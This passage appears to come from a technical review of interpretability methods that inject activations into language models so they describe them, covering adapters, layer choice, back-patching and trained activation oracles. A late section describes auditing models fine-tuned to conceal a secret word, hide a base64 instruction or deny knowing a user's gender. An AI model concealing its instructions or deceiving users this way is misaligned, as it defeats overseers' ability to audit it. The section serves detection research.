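| $\alpha h + b$ | 4,097 | 1.787 | 16.7% |
| $\alpha h + UV^\top h + b$, $r = 64$ | 528,000 | 1.619 | 19.8% |
| $UV^\top h + b$, $r = 64$ | 528,000 | 1.646 | 19.3% |
| $Wh + b$ | 16.8 million | 1.743 | 17.5% |

Learning one scale for all features hardly helps. Adding the bias lowers the loss by another 2.76, about 85% of the total improvement from 4.834 to 1.619.

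That percentage overstates how much the bias helps the model understand a vector. The loss falls whenever the model gets better at predicting the label's text, including its style, and every label ended with a closing quotation mark and an end-of-reply marker. A constant vector can therefore lower the loss by making the model write a short phrase and stop, without providing any information about a particular feature. The gain in hit rate was more modest, from 30.1% for untrained injection to 46.1% with $\alpha h + b$, when both methods could try six scales.

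### What the bias says when there is no vector

If the input is the zero vector, $f(0) = b$, so the model describes only the bias. With an adapter trained on one set of SAE features, Llama generated a description of the assistant providing a list of options or alternatives. With the adapter trained on Wikipedia topics, it generated "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". Someone who didn't know the input was zero could easily mistake this for a successful reading.

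In another experiment, Pepper and colleagues wrote all the training labels in capital letters. After training, they multiplied each feature by a scale $s$ before passing it to the adapter. The injected vector was then $\alpha s h + b$, so a larger $s$ gave the feature more weight relative to the bias.

| Scale $s$ | Descriptions in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
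| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

At low scales the bias dominates, and the model writes generic descriptions in capitals. At high scales the model stops using capitals, and its descriptions eventually become inaccurate. For the event-handling feature, the model wrote "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING" at scales 1.3 and 2.1, but at 5.5 it wrote about a preposition. The bias thus produces the format and a default description, and the feature's vector replaces the default with a specific meaning when it is strong enough.

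Training makes the choice of scale matter less. With an adapter trained on ordinary labels, the descriptions of the event-handling feature had hit rates of 100%, 98% and 100% at scales 1, 2 and 3. That example was hand-picked, but across the SAE features, training also increased how many of the six scales gave accurate descriptions.

### Why the largest adapter overfits

The adapter with a full matrix reached a loss of 0.64 on its training labels but 1.743 on new ones, so it had largely memorised the training set. Stopping early didn't help, because after one pass through the data it was already doing worse than the low-rank adapter.

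On the Wikipedia topics, the full matrix performed best, with a loss of 1.160 versus 1.366 for $\alpha h + b$. Pepper and colleagues tested the matrix's descriptions by searching for the closest match among about 50,000 topics. The correct topic came first 82.9% of the time, compared with 0.04% for untrained injection.

They attribute the difference to the geometry of the vectors. Over 90% of the variation among the topic vectors lies in about 200 dimensions, whereas SAE features spread over nearly all 4,096. A matrix that receives inputs from only 200 dimensions has about $200 \times 4{,}096 \approx 0.8$ million effective parameters instead of 16.8 million, so it can memorise much less.

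The topics also had more descriptions per vector, but that probably doesn't explain the result. The full matrix still didn't overfit badly when each topic had a single label, and it still overfitted when each SAE feature had six.

After training on topics, the full matrix had low loss on them but transferred poorly to SAE features. Its hit rate on those features was 22.1%, worse than the 30.1% of untrained injection, while the topic-trained $\alpha h + b$ adapter scored 39.3%. The smaller adapter is therefore the safer choice for reading vectors unlike the training data.

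### Can descriptions beat the labels they came from?

On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, adapters trained on SAE labels produced better descriptions than the labels themselves. Every method had six candidates per feature.

| Method | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Adapter, $\alpha h + UV^\top h + b$ | 69.7% |
| Adapter, $\alpha h + b$ | 66.8% |
| Original label and five paraphrases | 60.4% |
| Original label repeated six times | 50.0% |
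| Untrained injection | 48.1% |

Pepper and colleagues use one round of tests to choose a candidate and a fresh round to score it, because taking the best of six scores would have inflated all of these numbers. Suppose a label makes the feature active in half of all conversations, and a researcher tests it six times with ten conversations each. The highest of the six scores will average about 70%, even though the label is the same in every test.

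The comparison with paraphrases is more informative, because variety alone raised the labels' score from 50.0% to 60.4%. Descriptions generated at six scales probably differ more from one another than paraphrases of one label do, so variety may also explain part of the remaining nine-point gap. The scores also apply only if the user can test the candidates, which requires the autoencoder as well as the vector.

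An adapter can beat its training labels because it has only a few thousand parameters, too few to reproduce the errors in tens of thousands of labels. Similarly, a straight line fitted to noisy points can be more accurate than the points. Many of the labels were poor. The one for the event-handling feature, about completing a code snippet, was shared by 51 features and had a hit rate of 2%. The adapter's advantage depends on the model and the test. On Gemma-2-9B, the best adapter scored 38.9% and the paraphrases 39.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best adapter only tied with the original labels when a judge used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate a feature.

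Larger models gained more from training. Pepper and colleagues had Qwen-2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights describe topics from vectors, and also asked them directly to describe each topic without naming it. The descriptions from vectors were worse, but the gap shrank as the models grew, so the gain didn't come only from knowing more about the topics. But larger models tend to have wider vectors, and these runs used full matrices, so the adapters grew too. The models with 14 and 32 billion weights have vectors of the same width, and the larger one scored lower at its best layer, 32.3% compared with 39.9%.

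### Adding a vector at a matched length

Instead of learning a scale, a researcher can take it from the activation already at the placeholder. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, who train models to answer questions about injected vectors, use the formula

$$h' = h + \|h\| \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $h$ is the placeholder's activation and $v$ the vector to inject. Dividing by $\|v\|$ gives $v$ length one, and multiplying by $\|h\|$ gives it the length of $h$. Suppose that $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (0, 50)$. The rescaled vector is $(0, 5)$, so

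$$h' = (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9)$$

This has length 9.5. Replacing $h$ with the raw $v$ would have given a vector of length 50, ten times the usual length. With norm-matched addition, the result is never longer than $2\|h\|$, and its length is about $1.4\|h\|$ if the two vectors are perpendicular.

Matching lengths is convenient when vectors come from many sources. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that norms vary considerably across models, token positions and fine-tuned versions of a model. But matching them also makes $v$ and $10v$ the same injection, so the receiving model can't distinguish a strong state from a weak one.

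Norm-matched addition resembles the adapter because both put a scaled vector plus a second term at the placeholder. The adapter puts $\alpha h + b$ there, where $b$ is a trained constant. Addition uses the placeholder's own activation instead of $b$. That activation has a size and offset typical for that layer, but unlike a trained bias, it contains no hint about how to answer.

Other researchers use different reference lengths. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) average the norm over all the tokens where they inject, then multiply that average by an adjustable strength. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses the typical norm at the chosen layer.

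Karvonen and colleagues switched from replacement to addition because training with replacement had made the placeholders' activations grow before the point of injection. They grew 20-fold when the researchers injected after the first layer and 100,000-fold when they injected after the second, where the growth occurred in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The researchers don't give a cause. One possibility is that replacement discards the activation at that point, so training does little to limit its size, whereas addition keeps it in the residual stream, where runaway growth would disrupt the later layers.

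Replacement can still work. The same researchers replaced the layer 0 activation in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with a vector of fixed length and trained all the model's weights. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had less success with Qwen3-8B. Every run that replaced the token embedding with a vector of fixed scale did significantly worse than norm-matched addition after the second layer. They didn't formally compare the two methods, which also differed in layer and scale, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

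An injected vector longer than $\|h\|$ may work better than one of equal length. Bauer and colleagues found that doubling the strength slightly improved overall performance and raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. They suggest that models normally spread their attention over many tokens and need a stronger vector to rely so heavily on one.

### Why an injected vector is readable at all

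If the layers share a coordinate system, a vector's meaning should survive a move from layer 19 to the input. The success of $\alpha h + b$ is good evidence for this. For any two vectors,

$$f(h_1) - f(h_2) = \alpha(h_1 - h_2)$$

so the adapter can't rotate anything or translate between different coordinates. All the information that distinguishes one feature from another reaches the model in its original directions. The scaled copy of the input also helps when the adapter has little other capacity. With $r = 4$, including it lowered the loss from 2.002 to 1.694.

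Pepper and colleagues also trained one adapter on SAE features from all 32 layers, without any information about which layer each feature came from. In a simpler test that allowed several tries, it had a hit rate of 65.7%, compared with 64.7% for 32 separate adapters. If each layer had its own coordinates, the separate adapters should have done much better. The researchers note that the bias might act as a general instruction that is useful at every layer, which would partly explain the result. But the bias is the same for every feature, so it can't explain how the adapter gets the features' meanings right.

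The shared system may not extend down to the input. Bauer and colleagues report that the residual stream at the first layer has very low cosine similarity to the stream at neighbouring layers, while the stream changes gradually across later layers. They think this is why injecting after the second layer worked better. The adapters still work at the token embeddings, perhaps because early layers pass the vector's content up to layers that can use it.

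Length may matter so much because a layer reads a vector well only if the vector resembles the layer's usual inputs. Shared coordinates don't explain the effect of length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, argues that injection in Patchscopes can push an ordinary language model into states unlike any that occurred in training, which it was never trained to decode. The need for resemblance would explain the failures at low and high scales. It would also explain why it is difficult to find one scale for all features, if features normally appear at different strengths. *The Temporal Residual* applies the same principle to a state carried from one token to the next, giving it the initial scale of a token embedding, but this is a design choice and doesn't test the explanation.

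The experiments with capital letters and zero vectors suggest that the bias mostly works as an instruction. It could also move every vector closer to the token embeddings. Measuring how close the adapted vectors come to real embeddings would help to separate the two roles, but Pepper and colleagues don't report this.

Injected vectors may also become readable mainly because the receiving model learns to read them. Untrained methods scored low in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, which is some evidence for this. Meng and colleagues trained only the layers above the injection, which left the features' coordinates unchanged, and their model could then describe features it had never seen. They also report that its descriptions were robust to changes in the prompt and the injection, which was not the case with untrained Gemma 2B. Some preparation seems necessary for the harder task of describing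 an activation well enough to rebuild it, since *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that training was unstable when it started from exact copies of the model.

For naming features and topics, though, changing the model's weights adds little. Pepper and colleagues trained a small update to the weights on the same data as their adapters. The updated model identified 81.6% of topics and had a hit rate of 62.3% on SAE features, compared with 82.9% and 59.2% for the adapter. A frozen model could already read these vectors almost as well, given a suitable scale and a constant vector that set the kind of answer it wrote.

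## Choosing the layers to take from and insert at

Injecting an activation requires choosing a source layer to take it from and a target layer to insert it at. Researchers often use the same layer number for both, so that the layers above receive the kind of vector they normally do. But a bad reading then has two possible explanations. The activation may not contain the answer at that layer, or it may contain the answer but enter the receiving model too late for the model to use it.

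### Taking the activation too early or too late

At the lowest layers, an activation contains little information beyond its own token. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say this is why every method in their next-token test did badly below layer 10, where the model is still combining its input tokens. Karvonen and colleagues trained their readers on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way up the source model. On yes/no questions about a text, the readers did well at those depths and also at 33% and 66%, which were not in the training data. They did much worse at 0% and 10%, perhaps partly because those depths lie outside the training range. But untrained methods also fail there, so missing information is probably part of the cause.

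Injection can also do worse than a probe when the vector comes from a late layer. In the experiments on attributes such as a country's largest city, injection consistently beat the probe at early source layers and matched or beat it at middle ones. Nearly all the cases where it lost came from late layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that activations in later layers are more geared towards predicting the next word. At "States" in "the United States Senate", for example, the next word is "Senate", and the name of the country's largest city doesn't help predict it. Consistent with this explanation, they cite a finding by Hernandez and colleagues that a linear method for extracting attributes showed no decline in late layers when the attribute was itself the next word.

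If a probe can still find the attribute in a late activation, the information is there, but in a form that the receiving model can't easily use. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think a more expressive function $f$ might recover it, though they didn't test this.

The best source layer therefore depends on what the researcher wants to read.

| Content | Source model | Source layers that worked best |
|---|---|---|
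| Next word | Four models of 6 to 13 billion weights | Layer 10 and above |
| Description of a named entity | Vicuna 13B | Around layer 5 |
| Attribute of an entity | GPT-J | Early to middle |
| State of an object in a story | Llama-2-70B | Later layers better than early ones |
| Topic of a request | Qwen-2.5, four sizes | 63–73% of the way up, but 38% in the 32-billion model |
| Secret a model was trained to keep | Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B | 50% better than 75% |

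In later layers, Chen and colleagues could read the state of an object more accurately, whereas attributes became harder to extract. A likely reason is that an attribute such as a country's largest city doesn't depend on the text, so the model can retrieve it soon after recognising the country's name. An object's state, such as whether a door is closed, depends on the story, and the model may need more layers to collect it from the preceding sentences.

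Pepper and colleagues, who produced the Qwen figures, took activations only from the middle half of each model's layers. The best layer could lie outside that range, especially for the models that performed best near its upper edge. Pepper and colleagues suggest that the 32-billion-parameter model, which has 64 layers compared with 48 in the 14-billion-parameter model, may use the extra layers to refine its output.

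### How the placeholder gets into the description

A vector inserted late leaves the placeholder's original activations in the earlier layers. If a researcher inserts one at "x" after layer 7, every word the model generates passes through the first seven layers before it can attend to the inserted vector. The model works out what its words refer to in those layers, so a generated word may already refer to the letter "x" by then.

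This mechanism causes placeholder contamination, which turned "Paris Hilton" into a "placeholder for a variable or concept" from layer 7. It also explains why the next-word test still worked at layers 18 to 22, even though the source and target layers were again the same. The placeholder was the last token of that prompt, so the model predicted the next word from the position where the inserted vector had replaced the original one.

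Contamination sets in at different layers for different names. Vicuna described Dwayne Johnson as a wrestler and actor up to layer 6, but at layer 7 it wrote "Abbreviation for the United States". At layer 10, it mixed the placeholder with the right answer and described James Bond as a variable representing the number of a film in the series. "Queen Victoria" showed no contamination through layer 10, the last layer tested. Neither did the published examples from Pythia 12B, including "Titanic" and "George Washington". Ghandeharioun and colleagues leave open why some models are more susceptible than others.

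The peak near layer 5 for entity descriptions is hard to interpret because the source and target layers rose together in that experiment. The decline after that peak could come from the activations or from contamination. The Queen Victoria example suggests that activations at layer 10 can still identify a person.

The attribute experiment separates the effects of the two choices because the researchers tried every source layer with every target layer. Success was highest when both layers were early to middle, and lower when either was late. The model could use up to 20 tokens to give its answer, so contamination can explain the failures at late target layers.

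Chen and colleagues varied the target layer while averaging over source layers, and found that layers below 20 generally worked best in their 80-layer model. They propose that a vector inserted later can't reach the last token of the prompt in time. In SelfIE's prompt, the words "Sure, I'll summarize your message:" separate the placeholders from the answer, so attention has to carry the vector's content across them, and a later insertion leaves fewer layers for this. In an open-ended description, this failure should make the model leave out the vector's content, whereas contamination would make it describe the placeholder. In Chen and colleagues' test, the model chose between two states of an object, so either failure would lower the accuracy.

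### Does it matter which early layer?

Inserting at the input embeddings removes contamination altogether. Pepper and colleagues used a meaningless reserved token as their placeholder, but they note that this precaution was unnecessary. SelfIE inserts at layer 3, which allows a little contamination but leaves nearly the whole model to process the vector.

Inserting so low has a disadvantage, because the residual stream changes sharply between the first layer and the next ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested how much this matters for a trained reader by injecting after the first or the second layer. On Llama-3.3-70B, injecting after the first layer lowered performance by 1–11% across three evaluations compared with injecting after the second, and injecting after the second gave about 10% lower training loss than injecting after the first. On Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they saw no significant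 difference in training loss and didn't run the evaluations.

They had expected the second layer to work better because the trained weights might handle a vector more easily at some distance from the embeddings. LatentQA, an earlier paper on a method of this kind, had found the first layer best. One extra layer out of 80 can hardly add much contamination or remove much processing, so the gap on Llama probably reflects how the lowest layers handle unfamiliar vectors. For a trained reader, choosing among the first few layers seems to matter much less than avoiding the upper ones.

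### Searching every layer for Plato

Llama-3.1-8B correctly completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens". Neither the prompt nor the answer mentions Plato, the link between them, which researchers call the bridge entity. If researchers can read Plato from an activation, the model may have worked in two steps without writing the first one down.

Pepper and colleagues looked for bridge entities in 500 questions of this kind, all of which the model answered correctly without written reasoning. The model could also name the bridge entity in each when asked. The researchers took activations from 32 layers and 20 token positions, and generated ten descriptions of each activation with the untrained method and ten with an adapter trained on Wikipedia topics. The adapter named the bridge entity at least once for 455 questions (91.0%), compared with 282 (56.4%)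 for the untrained method. The untrained method alone succeeded on only two questions.

As in the attribute test, giving credit if any attempt succeeds rewards guessing. Each method had $32 \times 20 \times 10 = 6{,}400$ attempts per question, so even a method with a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming Plato by luck on each attempt would name him at least once 47% of the time.

The share of descriptions that contain the right name is more informative. On the 280 questions where both methods succeeded, it was 4.26% with the adapter and 0.38% without it, or about 270 and 24 descriptions per question. If each description had a one in 10,000 chance of containing the right name, the average would be 0.64 per question.

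The adapter may owe part of its lead to its training data. It learned to name encyclopedia topics, many of them people, so it produces proper names more readily and names the right one by chance more often. An adapter trained on SAE features found the bridge entity in only 66.4% of questions, and many of its descriptions named the current token instead. Counting how often "Plato" appears in readings of questions about other authors would show how much of the lead comes from this tendency to produce names.

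A hit also doesn't prove that the source model had represented Plato, since the receiving model could produce the name from an activation that identifies only *The Republic*. And someone who didn't already know the bridge entity would have to find it among thousands of descriptions, about 96% of which don't mention it.

### Sending an activation through the layers again

An activation from a late layer inserted at an early one goes through the layers in between a second time. With $L$ layers in the model, source layer $\ell$ and target layer $\ell^*$, the total number of layers it passes through is

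$$\ell + (L - \ell^*)$$

In a 40-layer model, an activation taken from layer 25 and inserted at layer 10 goes through $25 + 30 = 55$ layers, 25 before it is taken and 30 after it is inserted. If the source and target layers are the same, the total is 40. The logit lens skips the remaining layers, so an activation from layer 25 goes through 25.

Inserting an activation at an earlier layer gives the receiving model more layers to process it. This makes the activation easier to read, but the result may be weaker evidence about the original run. Suppose a researcher takes an activation from layer 35 of a 40-layer model and inserts it at layer 3, and the model names a fact. The receiving model had 37 layers to work out the fact, whereas the source model had only five left and may have been unable to use it.

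In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens when models fail at questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They used Patchscopes to find where the bridge entity, John Lennon, first becomes readable at the word "Imagine". On questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity appeared in 49% of cases, first at layer 7.7 on average. The final answer appeared at the last token of the question in 71% of cases, first at layer 16.9 on average. The model seems to identify Lennon first and then look up his wife in higher layers. If the knowledge about his wife is available only in layers the computation has already passed, the model fails even though both facts are stored in it.

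To test this, Biran and colleagues took an activation from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position in the same prompt, and let the model continue. They applied this method, which they call back-patching, to two-step questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each step correctly when asked separately. For up to 66% of these questions, depending on the model, back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

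A 32-layer model has $32 \times 31 / 2 = 496$ pairs with the source above the target, so some of these successes may be luck. Finding the right pair also required knowing the answer, so back-patching is a diagnostic tool and not yet a way to answer questions. The timing evidence is mixed. On four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared up to three layers later in failed questions than in successful ones, but on the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

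To correct a model's answers to two-step questions, Ghandeharioun and colleagues also move the activation to a different position. In "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", they take the activation at the end of the question, where the model should have identified Microsoft, and insert it just before "the company that created". The model then in effect completes "The current CEO of Microsoft". Vicuna 13B answered 50% of the questions correctly this way, compared with 19.57% when it answered normally and 35.71% when prompted to think step by step.

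These percentages come from 46 questions, 33 of which ask about the country a food comes from. The repair counted as successful if any of the $40 \times 40 = 1{,}600$ pairs of layers worked, while the other two methods had one attempt each. The step-by-step baseline could generate only 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. Its score of 35.71% can't come from 46 questions, so it was probably measured on a different number. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept, and acknowledge using their knowledge of where each part of the question began.

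Activations from most source layers worked best when inserted at layers 6 to 16. On average, inserting at the source layer or an earlier one worked better than inserting at a later one. The researchers suggest that by later layers, the model has already processed "The current CEO of" and copied the result to the last position, so a new company name comes too late. The success of early target layers is also evidence that they can use vectors from much later layers without an adapter or rescaling.

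### Do models always take one step at a time?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question the idea that models solve such problems step by step as the layers rise. They applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. On two-step questions, Llama 3 8B followed the expected order, with the bridge entity readable at the subject by layer 4.6 on average and the answer readable at the last token by layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the final answer was readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. At the last token alone, the order was completely reversed:

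| Entity in a four-step question | Average first readable layer |
|---|---|
| First bridge entity | 19.4 |
| Second bridge entity | 13.2 |
| Third bridge entity | 6.1 |
| Final answer | 4.2 |

The earliest readable layer is a fragile measure because a single description that is correct by chance at a low layer can lower it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that readings from low layers are noisy. After they filtered out suspicious outputs, the final answer still appeared at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity in Llama 3. In GPT-J, however, the answer to four-step questions appeared at layer 9.5, after the first bridge entity at layer 5.4.

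They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that attention in later layers selects among them. Back-patching might then help by strengthening weak recall in the early layers, even if the model had not reached the second step too late. Both explanations require early layers to use a late activation, so they differ more about how models reason than about whether late-to-early injection works.

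### Feeding the last layer back into the first

The longest possible jump runs from the last layer to the input embeddings. *Coconut*, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses it to let a model reason without writing words. In latent reasoning, as *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes it, the model's next input is its previous hidden state instead of a token embedding, and it returns to text only for the answer. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) gives Coconut's rule as

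$$z_t = h_{t-1}$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the last-layer state at the previous step and $z_t$ the next input. Each step sends the state through the whole model again. Because the model never has to settle on one token, a single state could in principle represent several lines of reasoning at once.

Last-layer hidden states differ greatly from token embeddings. In Qwen3-1.7B, their average norms are about 45 and 3, respectively, according to *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* (2026), which applies latent reasoning to product recommendation. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) also reports large differences in mean and variance. The lowest layers were trained only on token embeddings, so feeding them raw hidden states can make training unstable, which may explain some of Coconut's limitations.

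Dividing the state by 14 or so would correct its length but not its direction. One remedy for the direction uses the model's own embedding matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and unembedding matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, whose rows are the tokens' input embeddings and output vectors. *LaTER* (2026) and LatentMAS, a system whose agents exchange hidden states, translate from one to the other with

$$\tilde{e} = h\,W_a, \qquad W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger} W_{\text{in}}$$

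Here $W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix isn't square. $W_a$ is the matrix that comes closest, over the whole vocabulary, to turning each output vector into the same token's input embedding. If the state points towards the output vector for "Lennon", $W_a$ should map it close to the input embedding of "Lennon".

This formula requires no training, and LaTER uses it to let strong reasoning models take several latent steps before they continue in words, with fewer tokens overall. But one matrix can't match every token exactly, and *SkillMem*'s (2026) analysis includes a term for the remaining error. The formula also has no effect in a model that uses the same matrix for input and output, because $W_a$ is then the identity.

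Another remedy builds the next input from token embeddings $e_i$:

$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i e_i, \qquad \alpha_i > 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

An input could be 70% "Lennon" and 30% "McCartney", for example. *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* uses such a mixture because it stays close to real embeddings in both length and direction. Its training checks every intermediate state against the vocabulary, and raw states drift away from the vocabulary. Methods for mathematics and logic don't impose that check, and some work with raw states when trained carefully. But the mixture discards whatever the state contains beyond the weights $\alpha_i$. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* tries to avoid this loss by combining the hidden state with the predicted distribution over tokens.

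These remedies fit the view that a model can use a vector inserted at the input when it resembles what the first layer normally receives. Last-layer states are easier to translate because they already point towards a next word, which has its own embedding. An activation from the middle of the model has no matching embedding, so a translation based on the vocabulary may lose much of what a researcher wants to read.

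### Diagnosing a bad reading

The table lists layer problems to check before concluding that an activation lacks the information. A wrong scale can cause some of the same symptoms.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The description fits only the last word of a name | Source layer too early | Take the activation a few layers higher |
| The output gives a likely next word but not the attribute | Source layer too late | Take it from an early or middle layer |
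| The model describes "x", a variable or a placeholder | Target layer too late, so generated words attend to the placeholder | Insert at the input or in the first few layers |
| The answer is fluent but ignores the vector | Target layer too late for attention to carry the content to the answer | Insert in the bottom quarter of the model, or put the placeholder last |
| A trained reader fails only on low source layers | Little information there, or layers missing from its training | Use middle layers, or add low layers to the training data |
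| The right answer appears at only a few of many layer pairs | Lucky guesses | Fix the layers in advance and compare with unrelated activations |
| The model knows two facts but can't combine them | The layers that could supply the second fact came too early | Back-patch from a later layer to an earlier one |
| Reasoning becomes unstable when last-layer states serve as inputs | Wrong length and direction for the first layer | Translate with $W_a$, mix token embeddings or train with the feedback |

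## Training a model to answer questions about injected vectors

A model that has not been trained to read injected vectors may not treat them as content. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) averaged the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct over a scientific document, inserted the result into a prompt in place of the document, and asked the model for the document's topic. The model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt only introduced a scientific abstract and let the model continue, the outputs gave some information about the topic, but 100 of 500 collapsed into repetition.

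Researchers can train the receiving model on injected vectors for which they already know the right answers, instead of searching for a better prompt. The trained model can then take dozens of vectors at once and answer a different question each time, but its answers depend on its training data as well as on the vectors.

### Questions about a hidden instruction

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. They compare their training method to how models learn to answer questions about images. A commercial language model first writes an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about it. The target model, whose activations the researchers want to read, then processes a conversation under that instruction. The researchers save its activations, inject them into a second model called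 the decoder, and fine-tune the decoder to answer the questions correctly. For example, the decoder might learn to answer "What is the assistant's tone?" with "Formal and professional".

The saved activations come from the instruction, from the user's message, or from the message and the reply together. In the last two cases, the decoder receives no activations from the instruction, so it has to infer the instruction from its effect on later tokens.

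*Understanding AI from the Inside* presents this training as a remedy for the unfamiliar states that Patchscopes can produce. It also says that generalisation remains difficult, since a decoder may work only on vectors and questions like those in its training data. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* was meant to include a comparison with LatentQA, but LatentQA could not be reproduced from the released code and checkpoint.

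### A million examples from three tasks

Karvonen and colleagues developed Activation Oracles to test how far such a reader generalises when its training is more varied. For example, a prompt for two activations from layer 18 is "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The first two question marks are placeholders. The researchers add one activation at each placeholder, using norm-matched addition after the oracle's second layer. The prompt includes the source layer because a single oracle learns to read activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model.

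The training data combines three tasks:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which tokens came just before or after these activations? |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes/no questions, such as whether a statement is true or a review is positive |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Questions from LatentQA about the assistant's instructions |

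Context prediction needs no labels, so any collection of text can supply more examples. The tokens to predict never overlap with those that supplied the activations, so the oracle cannot succeed by merely naming those tokens. In classification, two-thirds of the examples contain only one activation, because with a whole sentence of activations the oracle could often reconstruct the text and classify that instead. The researchers also vary which token near the end of the text they use, because always taking the same one made the oracle generalise poorly.

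The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, and low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + c\,BA$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices that share a dimension of size 64. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, training adjusts $2 \times 64 \times 4{,}096 \approx 524{,}000$ numbers instead of 16.8 million. Switching the correction off restores the target model, so during training one copy of the model can both produce the activations and learn to read them. Training took about 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor for Qwen3-8B and 90 processor-hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B.

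### Finding what a model was trained to hide

In the main tests, Karvonen and colleagues audited models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models.

In the first of three tests involving secrets, each of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B gives hints about one word, such as "moon", but never says it. The researchers sent the model a prompt demanding the word, saved its activations on that prompt, and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best baseline that also used the model's internals. An oracle that received no activations would get the same input for every secret word, so it could be right at most 5% of the time on average.

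In the second test, Llama-3.3-70B follows an extra instruction encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and conceals the instruction's content. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, while the best earlier interpretability method recovered 52%. GPT-4.1 shortened the oracle's conversational answers to the brief phrases required for grading. In the third test, a model assumes that the user is male or female but denies knowing the user's gender. The oracle identified the assumed gender 97% of the time, again outperforming the earlier interpretability methods.

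These baselines used pipelines of up to four steps that other researchers had tuned by hand for each task. The oracle used one question per task, chosen from two candidates because it did better on a separate set of prompts. But on one of the three tasks, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle. That method starts a user message with words like "The secret is" and has the model complete it.

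The fourth test used differences between activations. Karvonen and colleagues made six models by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B separately to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice or encourage risk-taking in extreme sports. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. An agent based on GPT-5 read ten of the oracle's descriptions of the difference and proposed what the fine-tuning was about.

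The average score was about 2 out of 5, the same as the Activation Difference Lens and slightly above agents that could only talk to the models. A score of 2 means identifying the rough topic, such as finance. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that higher scores were possible, because only one of the six models gave a significant share of misaligned answers outside its topic. However, a 3 required only the topic and a hint that something was wrong, and all six models had trained on bad advice. The oracle was more convenient to use, since it needed no adjustment despite never having trained on differences, while the Activation Difference Lens required about 100 trial outputs to tune its steering strength.

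### More examples or more kinds of examples?

Karvonen and colleagues added the three tasks one at a time and tested the resulting readers on 12 combinations of model and evaluation. Training on all three gave the best result in ten combinations and came within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Each added task also added examples, so the improvement could come from the amount of data rather than the variety of tasks.

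To separate the effect of the mixture from the effect of quantity, they trained Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples from classification and system-prompt questions, and again on 400,000 examples of which 60% were context prediction. The model trained on the second mixture did better on most measures, even though only 160,000 of its examples had questions and answers. Training on the full million examples improved results further, so both the mixture and the quantity helped. The test involved one model and one added task, so it can't show whether variety in general helps or whether context prediction is unusually useful. Quantity also mattered for question-and-answer data in a separate project, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), where the quality of the descriptions kept rising up to the largest set of 951,000 pairs.

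The choice of activations and the learning rate can matter as much as the extra data. On the secret-word test, a reader trained only on system-prompt questions scored 4.4% with activations from the whole prompt and 21.6% with a single activation from the marker that opens the model's reply. An auditor who didn't know the secret couldn't have scored both options to pick the better one. Readers with this narrow training were also more sensitive to the learning rate. On the gender test, the best learning rate gave 91% and the second best gave 65%.

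### Vague answers and invented numbers

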